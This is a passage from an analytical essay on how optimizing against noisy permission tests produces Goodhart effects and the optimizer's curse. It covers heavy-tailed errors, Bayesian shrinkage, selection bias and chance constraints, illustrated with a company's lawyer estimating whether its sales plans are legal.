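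The engineers then confined the search to the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the data points. The resulting designs resembled the known engines. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) applies the same restriction to constraints learned from data, which is closer to a permission test. In the sales technique example, the restriction would stop the company at $x = 5$, where the true margin is a comfortable 0.5. The company would forgo the profit it could legally make between 5 and 7.1, and would not learn that this range was legal.

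#### Features the score leaves out

A score can also be wrong because it ignores something that matters. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about proxies that track only some of the relevant features. If resources are limited and every feature requires some of them, maximizing the proxy eventually drives the features it omits to their lowest possible values. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its publication count and floods journals with variations of the same paper. The proxy may still work well near the starting point, in which case Neth calls it "locally valid".

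An agent with a permission test can make a similar trade, even though it does not maximize the test's score, if neglecting a feature the test omits makes an action more valuable. Suppose the lawyer's checklist covers prices and notices but not how long customers wait on the phone to cancel. A company that wants as much profit as possible will then cut its phone staff as far as it can. Whether this breaks the law depends on how strict the law is about waiting times. Neth qualifies the theorem in a similar way, noting that minimizing an omitted feature is harmful only if that feature matters enough, and that the theorem describes the long run, so moderate optimization may still improve things.

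### Errors with thick tails

How bad regressional Goodhart can get depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the model $M = G + \xi$, where the error $\xi$ is independent of the goal $G$. They discard options with $M$ below a cut-off and examine whether $M$ still predicts $G$ among the rest as the cut-off rises.

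If the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the remaining options shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising, so the measure stays useful. Power-law errors produce extreme values far more often. If their tail is sufficiently thicker than the goal's, $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the options with the highest $M$.

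The reversal happens because an option with a low $G$ needs a large error to clear the cut-off, and with power-law errors, the larger an error has to be, the more it tends to overshoot. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the density of the error falls as $\xi^{-3.5}$, so an error that must be at least $x$ exceeds $x$ by two thirds of $x$ on average. Bad options that clear the cut-off therefore tend to have very high scores. When the goal is bounded, raising the cut-off first improves the expected goal, then lowers it back to the average for all options. For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even a measure with a correlation of 0.99 can become counterproductive for anyone who selects less than the top 14%.

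They assume independence for most of these results, and real errors often depend on the thing being estimated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For a goal and error that are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, they find that

$$E[G \mid M > t] \sim \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, t$$

as the cut-off $t$ grows. They require the goal to vary more than the error ($a > b$), which guarantees that the fraction is positive, so the goal still rises with the cut-off. The requirement matters. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$ the fraction is −0.25, which describes a very noisy lawyer who tends to be lenient with the worst plans. The higher she scores a plan, the less lawful it is likely to be.

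Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. As the cut-off rises, the expected goal of the selected options falls to its minimum. If the errors were independent of the goal, it would fall no further than the average over all options.

### What carries over to a pass-or-fail test

These results all concern options that score above a cut-off, as an action must to pass a permission test. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note that this setup could describe a satisficing agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. They prove that when the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the average true value of the admitted options approaches the average for all options as the cut-off rises.

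Making a permissibility test stricter may therefore eventually stop helping. Suppose again that the plans' true margins are normal and centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one. Two lawyers estimate these margins with errors that also have a standard deviation of one. The first lawyer's errors are normal, and the second's follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. The table shows how many plans with a given estimated margin are illegal. These are the plans a company would run if its search for profit led it to plans exactly at the threshold.

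| Estimated margin | Illegal if errors are normal | Illegal if errors are heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 10 | almost none | 34% |

Raising the required margin from 0 to 2 reduces the share of illegal plans with either lawyer. Raising it further to 4 removes nearly all the remaining illegal plans if the lawyer's errors are normally distributed, but roughly doubles their share if the errors are heavy-tailed. A true margin of 10 is so implausible that a lawyer with heavy-tailed errors who reports one has probably made a huge mistake, so her report is only weak evidence about whether the plan is legal.

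The reassuring result for normal errors applies less well here, because it describes what happens as the cut-off rises. A company that searches harder for profit leaves its cut-off at zero, so the search doesn't raise the margin by which its chosen plan passes. Normal errors keep an estimate informative, but a plan that barely passes can still be likely to break the law. In the earlier example of the extended discount, where the errors were also normal, 76% of such plans at the threshold were illegal.

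The reversed correlation at the top doesn't affect an agent that ignores scores once an action has passed, because it treats a plan that passes by 5 and one that passes by 0.1 as equally admissible. It would hurt the very cautious company that always runs the plan with the highest estimated margin. That company's risk of illegality fell towards zero as the list of plans grew when errors were normal, but with heavy-tailed errors a long enough list would bring the risk back up towards 50%.

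At a threshold of zero, thick tails mainly affect how serious the approved violations are, which matters a great deal if some violations are much worse than others. A plan with a true margin of −1 passes the lawyer with normal errors 16% of the time and the lawyer with heavy-tailed errors 9% of the time. A plan with a margin of −5 passes the first about once in 3.5 million reviews and the second about once in 620. If a company drafts a thousand plans that bad, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 0.03% with the first lawyer and 80% with the second.

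#### Normal errors with unequal spread

Even normally distributed errors can make a strict test fail if they are larger for worse options. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study systems that generate $N$ answers and return the highest-scoring one. They prove that if the noise is normal but its spread depends on the true quality, the quality of the selected answer approaches whichever level has the noisiest scores as $N$ grows. If that level is below average, the system eventually does worse than picking an answer at random.

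The same thing can happen when someone raises a threshold. Suppose familiar plans are legal, with a true margin of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while unfamiliar plans are illegal, with a true margin of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 4. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 cuts the share of legal plans admitted from 98% to 0.003%, but the share of illegal plans admitted only falls from 40% to 16%.

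#### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

The available evidence comes from reward models, which are AI models trained to score text by how good people would think it is. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found score distributions broadly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, answers with scores in the top eighth were correct less often than answers in the whole pool. All six involved writing code.

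Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can determine the tail of the error for a general-purpose AI, since nobody can write down the true goal, and that the harmful regime is a plausible default. The measurements give little support to that default, but they cannot rule out the harmful regime. Gui and colleagues also show that a defect confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until a system draws about $1/\delta$ candidates. A reward model that is wrong only in its top 0.1% of scores could therefore look fine in a test with 32 answers per question.

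Tail measurements are also of little use for assessing extremal Goodhart. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, readers objected that errors are rarely independent of true value. A reply on the post's behalf conceded that extremal Goodhart was "overall more important", though the post did not set out to model it. In the sales technique example, the lawyer could check every estimate she had ever made and find no error larger than 0.125, but her error at $x = 10$ would still be eight times that.

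## Whether Bayesian shrinkage removes the bias

If high estimates tend to be too high, an agent can lower them before it decides. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule for this. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before anyone has analyzed a particular option. It also specifies how far the estimates tend to be from the true values. It then computes a posterior, the distribution of the true values given the estimates, and ranks the options by their posterior means. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls this solution "rather straightforward", a description that later critics disputed.

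The same method works for margins. If the prior is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the errors are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior is normal too, with

$$E[m \mid \hat m] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat m - \mu), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[m \mid \hat m] = \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The posterior mean is the estimate minus the average error derived earlier, so noisier estimates move closer to $\mu$. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the appliance company example, where $\mu = 0$ and both standard deviations are one, an estimated margin of 1 shrinks to 0.5.

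The lawyer's estimates and the shrunken ones are unbiased in different senses. Her estimates of plans with a true margin of 1 average 1, but the plans she estimates at 1 have true margins that average 0.5. The company knows the estimate and not the true margin when it decides, so it needs the second average. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning".

Ranking options by their posterior means removes the optimizer's curse. The estimates determine which option the agent chooses, so given those estimates, the expected true value of the chosen option is its posterior mean. The expected surprise is therefore zero.

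### Dawid's principle

The statistician Philip Dawid (1994) stated the general version. A posterior is already based on all the data, including whatever led someone to pick out one option, so it is the same for that option as if they had picked it in advance. He concluded that "no further adjustment for selection is required" (quoted in Rasines and Young, 2020, *Bayesian Selective Inference*). This is surprising because in classical statistics, anyone who reports only the best of ten results has to correct for the selection.

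Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated the principle with simulated drug trials. Each of 1,000 runs had ten drugs, with true effects of standard deviation one and errors of standard deviation two. In half the runs he looked at a random drug, and in the other half at the drug with the highest estimate. The winners had higher estimates, but the average true effect at a given estimate was nearly the same in both groups. It rose by 0.19 per unit of estimate for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners, compared with 0.2 from the formula above.

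Senn attributes this to how much information such a prior contains. Someone who holds it claims to know how the true effects of all drugs of this kind are distributed, as if from thousands of very large trials. Given that knowledge, the nine losing estimates add nothing to what the winner's own estimate shows.

### The proof for permissions

Let $D$ stand for everything the agent knows when it chooses, including the estimated margins and the values of all the actions. Let

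$$p(a) = P(m(a) < 0 \mid D)$$

be the posterior probability that action $a$ is impermissible. The permission test admits $a$ only if $p(a) \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated violation rate. The agent takes the most valuable action that passes, $a^*$. If none passes it does nothing, which we assume is permitted.

The agent computes $a^*$ from $D$, so given $D$ there is no remaining uncertainty about which action $a^*$ is. Hence

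$$P(m(a^*) < 0 \mid D) = p(a^*) \le \varepsilon .$$

This holds for every possible $D$, so it also holds on average over them:

$$P(m(a^*) < 0) = E[p(a^*)] \le \varepsilon .$$

The number of actions doesn't appear in the proof, so the bound is the same whether the agent searches through ten plans or ten million, or stops as soon as it finds one it likes. This is consistent with the earlier result that a test which wrongly admits 5% of impermissible actions will almost certainly admit at least one out of a hundred. That 5% is the probability that an action passes, given that it is impermissible, while $\varepsilon$ limits the probability that an action is impermissible, given the data. If attractive plans are mostly illegal and the agent's prior reflects this, $p(a)$ is higher for all of them and fewer pass.

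The bound excludes many legal plans. In the illustration, a tolerated violation rate of 5% requires an estimated margin of at least 2.33. Only 5% of plans pass, compared with half under the plain test, and the company rejects nine in ten legal plans. On average, 2.5% of the plans that pass are illegal, and the figure is 5% for plans exactly at the threshold.

The rule also removes the advantage that unfamiliar plans had. If the lawyer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar plans and 2 for unfamiliar ones, the rule requires an estimated margin of 0.92 for a familiar plan and 7.36 for an unfamiliar one. Fewer than one unfamiliar plan in a thousand will get an estimate that high.

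#### Why the posterior mean is not enough

A company might instead shrink the estimates and admit every plan whose posterior mean margin is at least zero. In the illustration, the posterior mean is half the original estimate, so it has the same sign and the same plans pass. The company would have a more accurate forecast of how lawful its plans are, but a quarter of the plans it admits would still be illegal, as would half of those at the threshold.

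The mean can mislead even more when the posterior is skewed. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of a margin of −0.1 and a 10% chance of a margin of 1. Its mean margin is 0.01, so it passes despite a 90% chance of being illegal. Averaging makes sense for profit, where a large gain can make up for several small losses, but a small chance of complying by a wide margin doesn't make up for a large chance of narrowly breaking the law.

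### The prior must depend on value

The proof assumes that $p(a)$ is the correct probability given everything that influenced the choice. An agent that searches for value chooses partly by $u(a)$, so $D$ has to include $u(a)$, and the agent has to estimate how often plans *this profitable* are lawful.

Suppose plans in general have margins with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while very profitable plans have margins with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. The lawyer's errors have standard deviation 1, and she estimates the margin of a very profitable plan at 1. If she uses the general prior, the posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5, and the plan has an 8% chance of being illegal. If she uses the prior for very profitable plans, the posterior mean is 0, and the plan has a 50% chance of being illegal.

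Of all plans with an estimated margin of 1, whatever their profit, about 8% are indeed illegal. But the company only runs the most profitable plan that passes. If it tolerates a 5% violation rate and uses the general prior, it will require an estimated margin of 1.33. When its search finds very profitable plans at that threshold, 41% of them will be illegal.

An agent could learn from past cases how margins depend on value. But if it seeks more value than any past case had, it must extrapolate that relation, which may not hold at higher values (extremal Goodhart).

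### Using all the estimates

Senn's first simulation assumed that each drug's true effect was independent of the others. In the second, the true effects within each group of ten drugs shared a component, as those of chemically related drugs might. The random drugs and the winners now followed clearly different lines, so someone who looked only at the winner's own estimate would misjudge that drug's true effect. The other nine estimates were now informative, because they helped to show whether the group as a whole was effective.

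Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, derived the size of this bias. In terms of margins, their model works as follows. The true margins have variance one, of which a share $\gamma^2$ is specific to each plan and the rest is common to the whole batch. The errors have variance $\sigma^2$, of which a share $\eta^2$ is specific to each plan and the rest is common. Let $\hat m_*$ be the largest estimate in the batch and $m_*$ the true margin of the same plan. An agent that shrinks $\hat m_*$ without considering the other estimates will overestimate the margin by

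$$E[m_* \mid \hat m_*] - E[m_* \mid \hat m_*,\ \hat m_* \text{ is the largest}] = \frac{\sigma^2(\eta^2-\gamma^2)}{1+\sigma^2}\sum_i h_i .$$

The sum runs over the other plans. Each $h_i$ is the probability density of plan $i$'s estimate at the point where it would tie with the winner, given the winner's estimate and that no other estimate is higher. Densities are never negative, so the bias has the same sign as $\eta^2 - \gamma^2$.

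If the errors are more specific to each plan than the margins are ($\eta > \gamma$), the agent overestimates the winner. Low estimates for the other plans then suggest that the batch is poor and that the winner's high estimate is partly luck. If the errors are more widely shared than the margins ($\eta < \gamma$), the agent underestimates the winner. Low estimates for the other plans then suggest that the reviewer is strict with everything. If the two shares are equal, the other estimates carry no extra information and the bias is zero.

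In one of Lu and Deng's examples, there are ten options and the errors have a standard deviation of two. Half the variance of the true values is common to all the options, but the errors are independent. When the winner's estimate is 3.25, which is fairly typical, shrinking it alone gives 0.65, while the correct figure is 0.40. Simple shrinkage removes about nine tenths of the overestimate, but the remaining 0.25 is large compared with the true value.

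The appliance company selects by profit, not margin, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. But the failure of all the more profitable plans has a similar effect. If mistakes of fact are independent, those failures count against the plan that passed, as in the earlier case of one approval after twenty rejections. If the lawyer may be reading a statute too strictly, they count slightly in the plan's favor.

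An agent that conditions on all the estimates has no such bias, whatever $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are. But it has to know both to do this, and Senn notes that a prior for a single estimate does not supply them. Once the agent considers a second option, it also needs assumptions about how much the options have in common.

### Asking until someone says yes

Senn's blog post *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013) gives a case in which even a Bayesian must allow for selection. An experimenter takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten samples of 20, and reports only the sample with the highest mean. A company does the same if it asks ten lawyers about one plan and shows its board only the most favorable opinion. If the plan's true margin is −1 and the lawyers' errors are independent with a standard deviation of one, a single lawyer will say the plan is legal 16% of the time,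 but at least one of the ten will say so 82% of the time.

Yekutieli (2018), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, explains the difference with an example about students. Their true ability varies with a standard deviation of one, and measuring it adds an error with the same standard deviation. A college admits students whose measured ability is above zero. A professor who meets an admitted student with a measured ability of 1 should predict a true ability of 0.5, the usual shrunken estimate. A school teacher, by contrast, may use only measurements above zero, so the measurement for every student, however weak, is one that landed above zero. From a measurement of 1, this teacher should predict a true ability of only about 0.1.

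In the professor's case, selection removes weak students along with their low measurements. Yekutieli calls ability "random" here, and no correction is needed. In the teacher's case the student stays the same and selection acts only on the measurements, so Yekutieli calls ability "fixed". If $\pi(m)$ is the prior, $f(\hat m \mid m)$ is the density of the estimate, and $q(m)$ is the probability that an action with true margin $m$ passes, the two posteriors are

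$$\text{random: } \pi(m)\,f(\hat m \mid m), \qquad \text{fixed: } \frac{\pi(m)\,f(\hat m \mid m)}{q(m)},$$

each up to a constant. Dividing by $q(m)$ gives more weight to margins that rarely pass.

The fixed case can arise with permissions when a company resubmits a plan, perhaps with trivial rewording, until the lawyer approves it. Suppose each review has an independent error and the approved version has an estimated margin of 1. In the usual illustration, the plan has a 24% chance of being illegal if the company submitted it once, and a 45% chance if the company would have kept resubmitting until it passed and has no record of how many tries it took.

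This doesn't contradict Dawid's principle. If $k$ reviews failed before the one that passed, the likelihood of that history is $(1-q(m))^k f(\hat m \mid m)$. When $k is unknown, summing this geometric series over every possible $k$ gives $f(\hat m \mid m)/q(m)$, which is Yekutieli's correction. A company that had kept all the failed reviews could condition on them and would need no correction. The error comes from throwing away data that affected the choice, much as it did when the agent ignored value or the other estimates.

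Rasines and Young note that it is often unclear whether a quantity counts as fixed or random, and they recommend the corrected posterior to avoid possible bias. This is the cautious choice for a permission test, because dividing by $q(m)$ shifts the posterior toward impermissibility.

### Priors that are meant to be neutral

An agent that knows little about an action might choose a very wide prior so that its assumptions have little influence. This often works well without selection, but when the agent selects among actions based on their estimates, a wide prior can bring back most of the bias.

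In Dawid's example, as Rasines and Young present it, a statistician estimates $\theta$ from a measurement whose error has standard deviation one, but reports the result only if the measurement is above zero. With a normal prior of mean zero and standard deviation $\lambda$, the posterior mean is $\lambda^2/(1+\lambda^2)$ times the measurement. When $\lambda$ is large, this factor is close to one, so there is almost no shrinkage.

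The wide prior makes a strong assumption, even when a company adopts it out of ignorance. With $\lambda = 10$, there is only an 8% chance that $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1. Applied to margins, this means that nearly every plan is either flagrantly illegal or far inside the law, and few are borderline. If that were true, the lawyer's small errors would rarely change a verdict and the company could take her estimates at face value.

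Yekutieli simulated a typical problem in genetics. He generated 100,000 effects, most close to zero, measured each with noise, and used a standard procedure to select the 932 most striking. With the correct prior, 95% intervals contained the true value for 95% of the selected effects. With a flat prior, they contained it for only 65% of the selected effects but 95% of all 100,000, so a check on the full list would not have revealed the problem.

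Dawid later commented, through the host of Senn's post, that sensitivity to the prior can be "enormously inflated" when people select what to study after seeing the data, especially when they optimize. He added that an uncritical choice of prior may then lead to conclusions one should not believe.

Even a correct prior gives a guarantee only on average. Rasines and Young tested 90% intervals with a standard normal prior, errors of variance 0.2, and the same rule of reporting only positive measurements. The intervals often missed low true values. Each interval reaches only 0.67 below a posterior mean that is always positive, so it can never contain a true value below −0.67. Better coverage of higher values offsets this in the average. In a permission test, the serious violations are the options that pass despite very low true margins, and the agent's stated range for these would always be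 too optimistic.

### A wide search through a flawed model

Yudkowsky objects that the Bayesian remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect knowledge of how noisy each estimate is. If either is badly wrong for some options, a search over a very wide range will probably select one of those options because of the error.

In a made-up example, a company uses a standard normal prior and assumes that its lawyer's errors always have a standard deviation of 0.5. It tolerates a 5% violation rate, so it requires an estimated margin of at least 0.92. The company is right about the errors for 99% of plans. The other 1% look familiar but involve something the lawyer doesn't understand, and for them the standard deviation is 2. If the company considers a thousand illegal plans, all with a true margin of −1, the chance that at least one of the 990 well-understood plans passes is 6%. The chance that at least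 one of the other ten passes is 84%, so those ten account for nearly all the illegal plans that can be expected to get through.

We can also put a limit on the damage. Suppose that for each action, independently, the agent's model is correct with probability $1-\delta$, and that otherwise the action's margin and estimate could be anything. With $n$ actions, the model is correct for all of them with probability $(1-\delta)^n$, and in that case the proof above applies. The probability that the selected action is impermissible is therefore at most

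$$(1-\delta)^n\,\varepsilon + 1 - (1-\delta)^n .$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 5% and $\delta$ at 0.1%, this bound is 6% for ten actions and 65% for a thousand. These are worst cases, since a flaw does harm only if it makes an impermissible action pass and that action is valuable enough to be chosen. But unlike the original bound of $\varepsilon$, this one grows with the length of the search. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against an agent that considers millions of options and much weaker against a company that considers thirty.

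Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that there are limits to how far an agent can avoid this problem by using a better model. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about is smaller than that world and cannot hold a complete description of it. The true state of the world is then missing from the hypotheses it considers, and many theoretical guarantees for Bayesian reasoning no longer hold. A lawyer is in this position when a court decides a case on grounds she had never thought of.

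### Where would the prior come from?

In his lecture notes, Ben-Haim describes the Bayesian remedy and then asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. The same question is central to *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Smith accepts that the remedy may be excellent for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of the outcomes. But most charitable programmes have no such record, and some causes are entirely new.

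Smith borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that needs something we usually don't have, in this case a well-founded prior. Smith writes that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Some people fill the gap by treating all possibilities as equally likely, which works well in some situations and terribly in others.

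Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had suggested relying on intuition, since the brain combines far more information than anyone can write down. Smith agrees that intuitions deserve weight but doubts that they are priors. Anyone who had a prior could draw it and do the calculation, even if they couldn't justify its shape, yet Karnofsky thought a formal calculation was rarely reasonable. Smith considers relying on intuition in this way to be ordinary critical thinking, and he worries that calling it Bayesian makes it seem more authoritative than it is.

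The objection seems at least as strong for permissions. A consumer lawyer can learn from court decisions, but these are mostly about plans that someone carried out and someone else challenged. For a disputed moral question, there may be no case where anyone has learned the true margin.

#### Replies

In the discussion under *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, one reader replied that people can always specify a prior, and that any particular prior is hard to defend but equally hard to attack. The reader also asked how anyone would adjust for the curse without using probability at least implicitly. Smith answered that he had no complete solution, but suggested favoring options that look good under several different models. The reader had already objected that the curse would still apply, because the option that looks good under the most models will have been lucky in the models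 used to assess it.

That reply is correct but incomplete. Taking the estimates at face value amounts to using a flat prior, which is itself a strong assumption, so an agent who refuses to choose a prior isn't neutral. The practical question is how wrong a prior can be and still do better than a flat one.

The table again covers the very profitable plans, whose margins have mean −1. The company tolerates a 5% violation rate, but it may be using the wrong prior. The normal priors and the lawyer's errors all have a standard deviation of 1.

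| What the company assumes (illustration) | Estimated margin it requires | Illegal among plans exactly at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it admits any estimate of at least zero | 0 | 76% |
| Flat prior | 1.64 | 32% |
| Prior mean +1, correct for plans in general | 1.33 | 41% |
| Prior mean 0, halfway to the correct one | 2.33 | 17% |
| Prior mean −1, correct for these plans | 3.33 | 5% |

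A rough prior for the right group of actions can be better than no prior, and better than an accurate prior for the wrong group. A company that only half appreciates how dubious very profitable plans tend to be cuts its violations at the threshold from 32% to 17%. The general prior is worse than a flat one, even if the company estimated it carefully from a great deal of data, because it makes the company trust the plans it should suspect.

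Smith's own example of a mistake has a similar structure. When asked where effective altruists had gone wrong, he named mass deworming in areas with only light infections. The case for it extrapolates from a study of people with much heavier infections and other kinds of worms.

The last row of the table shows that with the correct prior, only about one in 900 of these very profitable plans passes. The company avoids the bias mostly by giving up such plans.

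### Which errors shrinkage can correct

The method doesn't require the record of true outcomes that Smith demands. In Smith and Winkler's hierarchical approach, the agent estimates the prior from the whole set of estimates. If the company knows the variance of its lawyer's errors, it can subtract that from the variance of her estimates to get the variance of the true margins. It can measure the error variance without finding out whether any plan was legal, by having a second lawyer review the same plans independently. If both lawyers' errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between their estimates has variance $2\sigma^2$.

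In the usual illustration, the estimates have a variance of 2, and so do the differences between the two lawyers' estimates. The company infers that the errors and the true margins each have a variance of 1, so it shrinks the estimates by half, which is exactly right. It still has to do this separately for plans at different levels of profit. Even a less careful company can remove some of the bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that people's priors are generally wider than the true distribution, which leaves some of the bias in place. For example, a company that thinks the margins have a standard deviation of 3, when it is really 1, removes a fifth of the overestimate.

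This method only detects errors that the two lawyers don't share. Suppose half of the error variance comes from doctrines that both learned from the same textbooks. The differences between their estimates then have a variance of only 1, and the company infers an error variance of 0.5 and a true variance of 1.5. It shrinks the estimates by a quarter when it should shrink them by half. If it tolerates a 5% violation rate, 17% of the plans that just meet its threshold will be illegal.

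If every error is shared, the lawyers never disagree, so the company concludes that their estimates are exact and doesn't shrink them. The company also can't detect a reading of the law that is too lenient by the same amount for every plan. Such a reading raises both the estimates and the average toward which the company shrinks them, so each plan's margin remains overestimated by the full amount. To correct these errors, the company would need information from outside the reviews, such as a court ruling, or a prior that allows for all its lawyers being wrong. It could also bound the risk by assuming the worst reading of the law it finds plausible.

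## Whether calibrated uncertainty about a boundary removes the bias

A lawyer may know how unsure she is about a rule without knowing in which direction she is wrong. The appliance company could use that uncertainty by staying far enough from the boundary that it probably hasn't crossed it. This is easiest to study when there is only one boundary and the error about its location is the same for every action.

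Suppose the law allows a "limited" discount to run for at most $b$ days, nobody at the company knows $b$, and each extra day brings in more money. A discount of $x$ days has a true margin of $m(x) = b - x$. If the lawyer's best estimate of the limit is $\hat b$, her estimated margin is $\hat m(x) = \hat b - x$, so her error is $\hat b - b$ however long the discount runs.

If the lawyer's error is the same for every discount length, a company seeking profit can't single out the length she was most lenient about. Suppose she makes a single error about the legal limit, with a standard deviation of ten days. The company runs the discount for her estimated limit of $\hat b$ days, which is too long only half the time. If she instead judged each length separately, with independent errors of the same size, and the company ran the longest discount she approved, it would break the law 99% of the time,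 and the median discount would be 11 days too long.

Breaking the limit half the time is still a lot, and selection isn't the cause here. The company doesn't overestimate its margin on average, but it has left no room for error. *Validating Optimization with Uncertain Constraints* (Lam and Qian, 2019) makes the same point about optimization in general. If the best solution lies on the boundary of what is allowed, an optimizer that relies on a point estimate of the constraint will break it with a probability of roughly one half. More precise estimates don't lower this probability. If the lawyer's typical error shrinks from ten days to one, the company still overshoots just as often, though by less.

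The figure of one half assumes a symmetric belief. If the belief is skewed, acting on the mean can be worse. The earlier plan, for example, had a positive mean margin but a 90% chance of being illegal.

### Keeping a distance from the limit

Let $F(x)$ be the probability the agent assigns to the limit being below $x$. This is also its probability that action $x$ is impermissible, so $x$ passes the permission test if $F(x) \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated violation rate. Since value rises with $x$, the agent takes the largest $x$ that passes. If its belief has a continuous density, this is the $\varepsilon$-quantile $x_\varepsilon$, where $F(x_\varepsilon) = \varepsilon$.

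The belief is calibrated at this quantile if, over many such problems, the true limit falls below $x_\varepsilon$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. Then

$$P(b < x_\varepsilon) = \varepsilon .$$

For a normal belief centered on 30 days with a standard deviation of 10, a tolerance of 5% gives a discounted limit of 13.6 days, and a tolerance of 1% gives 6.7 days.

This rule removes the unexpected excess of violations. A company that tolerates a 5% risk and can adjust a discount day by day will extend it until the risk reaches 5%, so it breaks the law in 5% of such decisions, as it expected. In the earlier example with separate plans, the same tolerance led to violations among only 2.5% of the plans that passed, because many had a risk well below 5%. The company extending a discount would stop before the threshold only if it had another reason to. If profit peaked at 10 days, for example,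 it would stop there, and its risk would be 2.3%.

Under this rule, a company with a better lawyer breaks the law just as often. If the standard deviation falls from 10 days to 5, the company extends the discount from 13.6 days to 21.8 and still violates 5% of the time, and those violations add up over many decisions. When it does violate, it overshoots by an average of 2.1 days instead of 4.2.

The result also depends on the lower tail of the belief being right. If the company thinks the standard deviation is 5 days when it is really 10, it will run the discount for 21.8 days and break the law 21% of the time.

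### A penalty instead of a limit

An agent might instead weigh violations against value. Suppose that each unit of $x$ is worth one unit of value and that the agent loses $L$ if $x$ turns out to be above $b$. Its expected payoff is $x - L\,F(x)$. If $f$ is the density of its belief, the payoff stops rising where

$$L\,f(x) = 1 .$$

At that point, the value of going slightly further equals the expected penalty it adds. The point is a maximum only where the density is rising, so that each further step is riskier than the last. Where the density is falling, it is a minimum.

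With a standard normal belief and $L = 10$, the agent stops 1.66 standard deviations below its best estimate and violates the boundary 4.8% of the time. With $L = 100$, it stops 2.72 standard deviations below it and violates the boundary 0.3% of the time. As with the quantile rule, a calibrated agent has the nonzero violation rate it expected.

The model needs a cap on $x$ because, once an action is almost certainly over the limit, going further adds value and hardly any penalty. With $L = 10$, an agent that can go more than 7.9 standard deviations beyond its best estimate does better by accepting the penalty and going as far as it can. If $L$ is below about 2.5, the payoff always rises with $x$, so the agent always goes to the cap.

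A fixed penalty also makes the violation rate depend on how much the agent knows:

| Standard deviation of the belief | Violations if $L = 10$ | Violations if $L = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.7% |

Under the quantile rule, the violation rate would be $\varepsilon$ in every row. Under a penalty, the agent that knows least violates the boundary most often, because it would have to give up more value to keep the same level of safety.

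Sun (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, mentions a one-time penalty of this kind for governments that overspend a budget, but mostly studies a cost proportional to the overrun, such as interest on borrowed money. In the discount model, a proportional penalty gives the quantile rule again. If the agent loses $\lambda$ for each unit by which $x$ exceeds $b$, the slope of its expected payoff is $1 - \lambda F(x)$, so it stops where $F(x) = 1/\lambda$. A penalty of 20 per unit of overrun is therefore equivalent to a tolerated violation rate of 5%.

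### Choosing strategies within a budget

In operations research, a limit on the probability of a violation is known as a chance constraint. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Minkyoung Kim and Beakcheol Jang (2026) compare it with simpler rules. Their planner has a finite list of strategies, each a series of interventions such as treatments or engine overhauls, and wants the best outcome within a budget $B$. Strategy $g$ has an uncertain total cost $C(g)$, with estimated mean $\hat C(g)$ and estimated standard deviation $\hat\sigma(g)$. The planner picks the strategy with the best estimated outcome among those that pass one of these tests:

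| Rule | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | $\hat C(g) \le B$ |
| Margin | $\hat C(g) + \kappa\,\hat\sigma(g) \le B$ |
| Chance constraint | $P(C(g) > B) \le \varepsilon$ |

The point-estimate rule is the plain permission test applied to a budget, so it favors strategies whose cost the planner has underestimated. The margin rule reduces overruns, but a planner has no obvious way to choose $\kappa$, since a margin of one standard deviation doesn't correspond to any stated risk. The chance constraint lets the planner state the risk directly.

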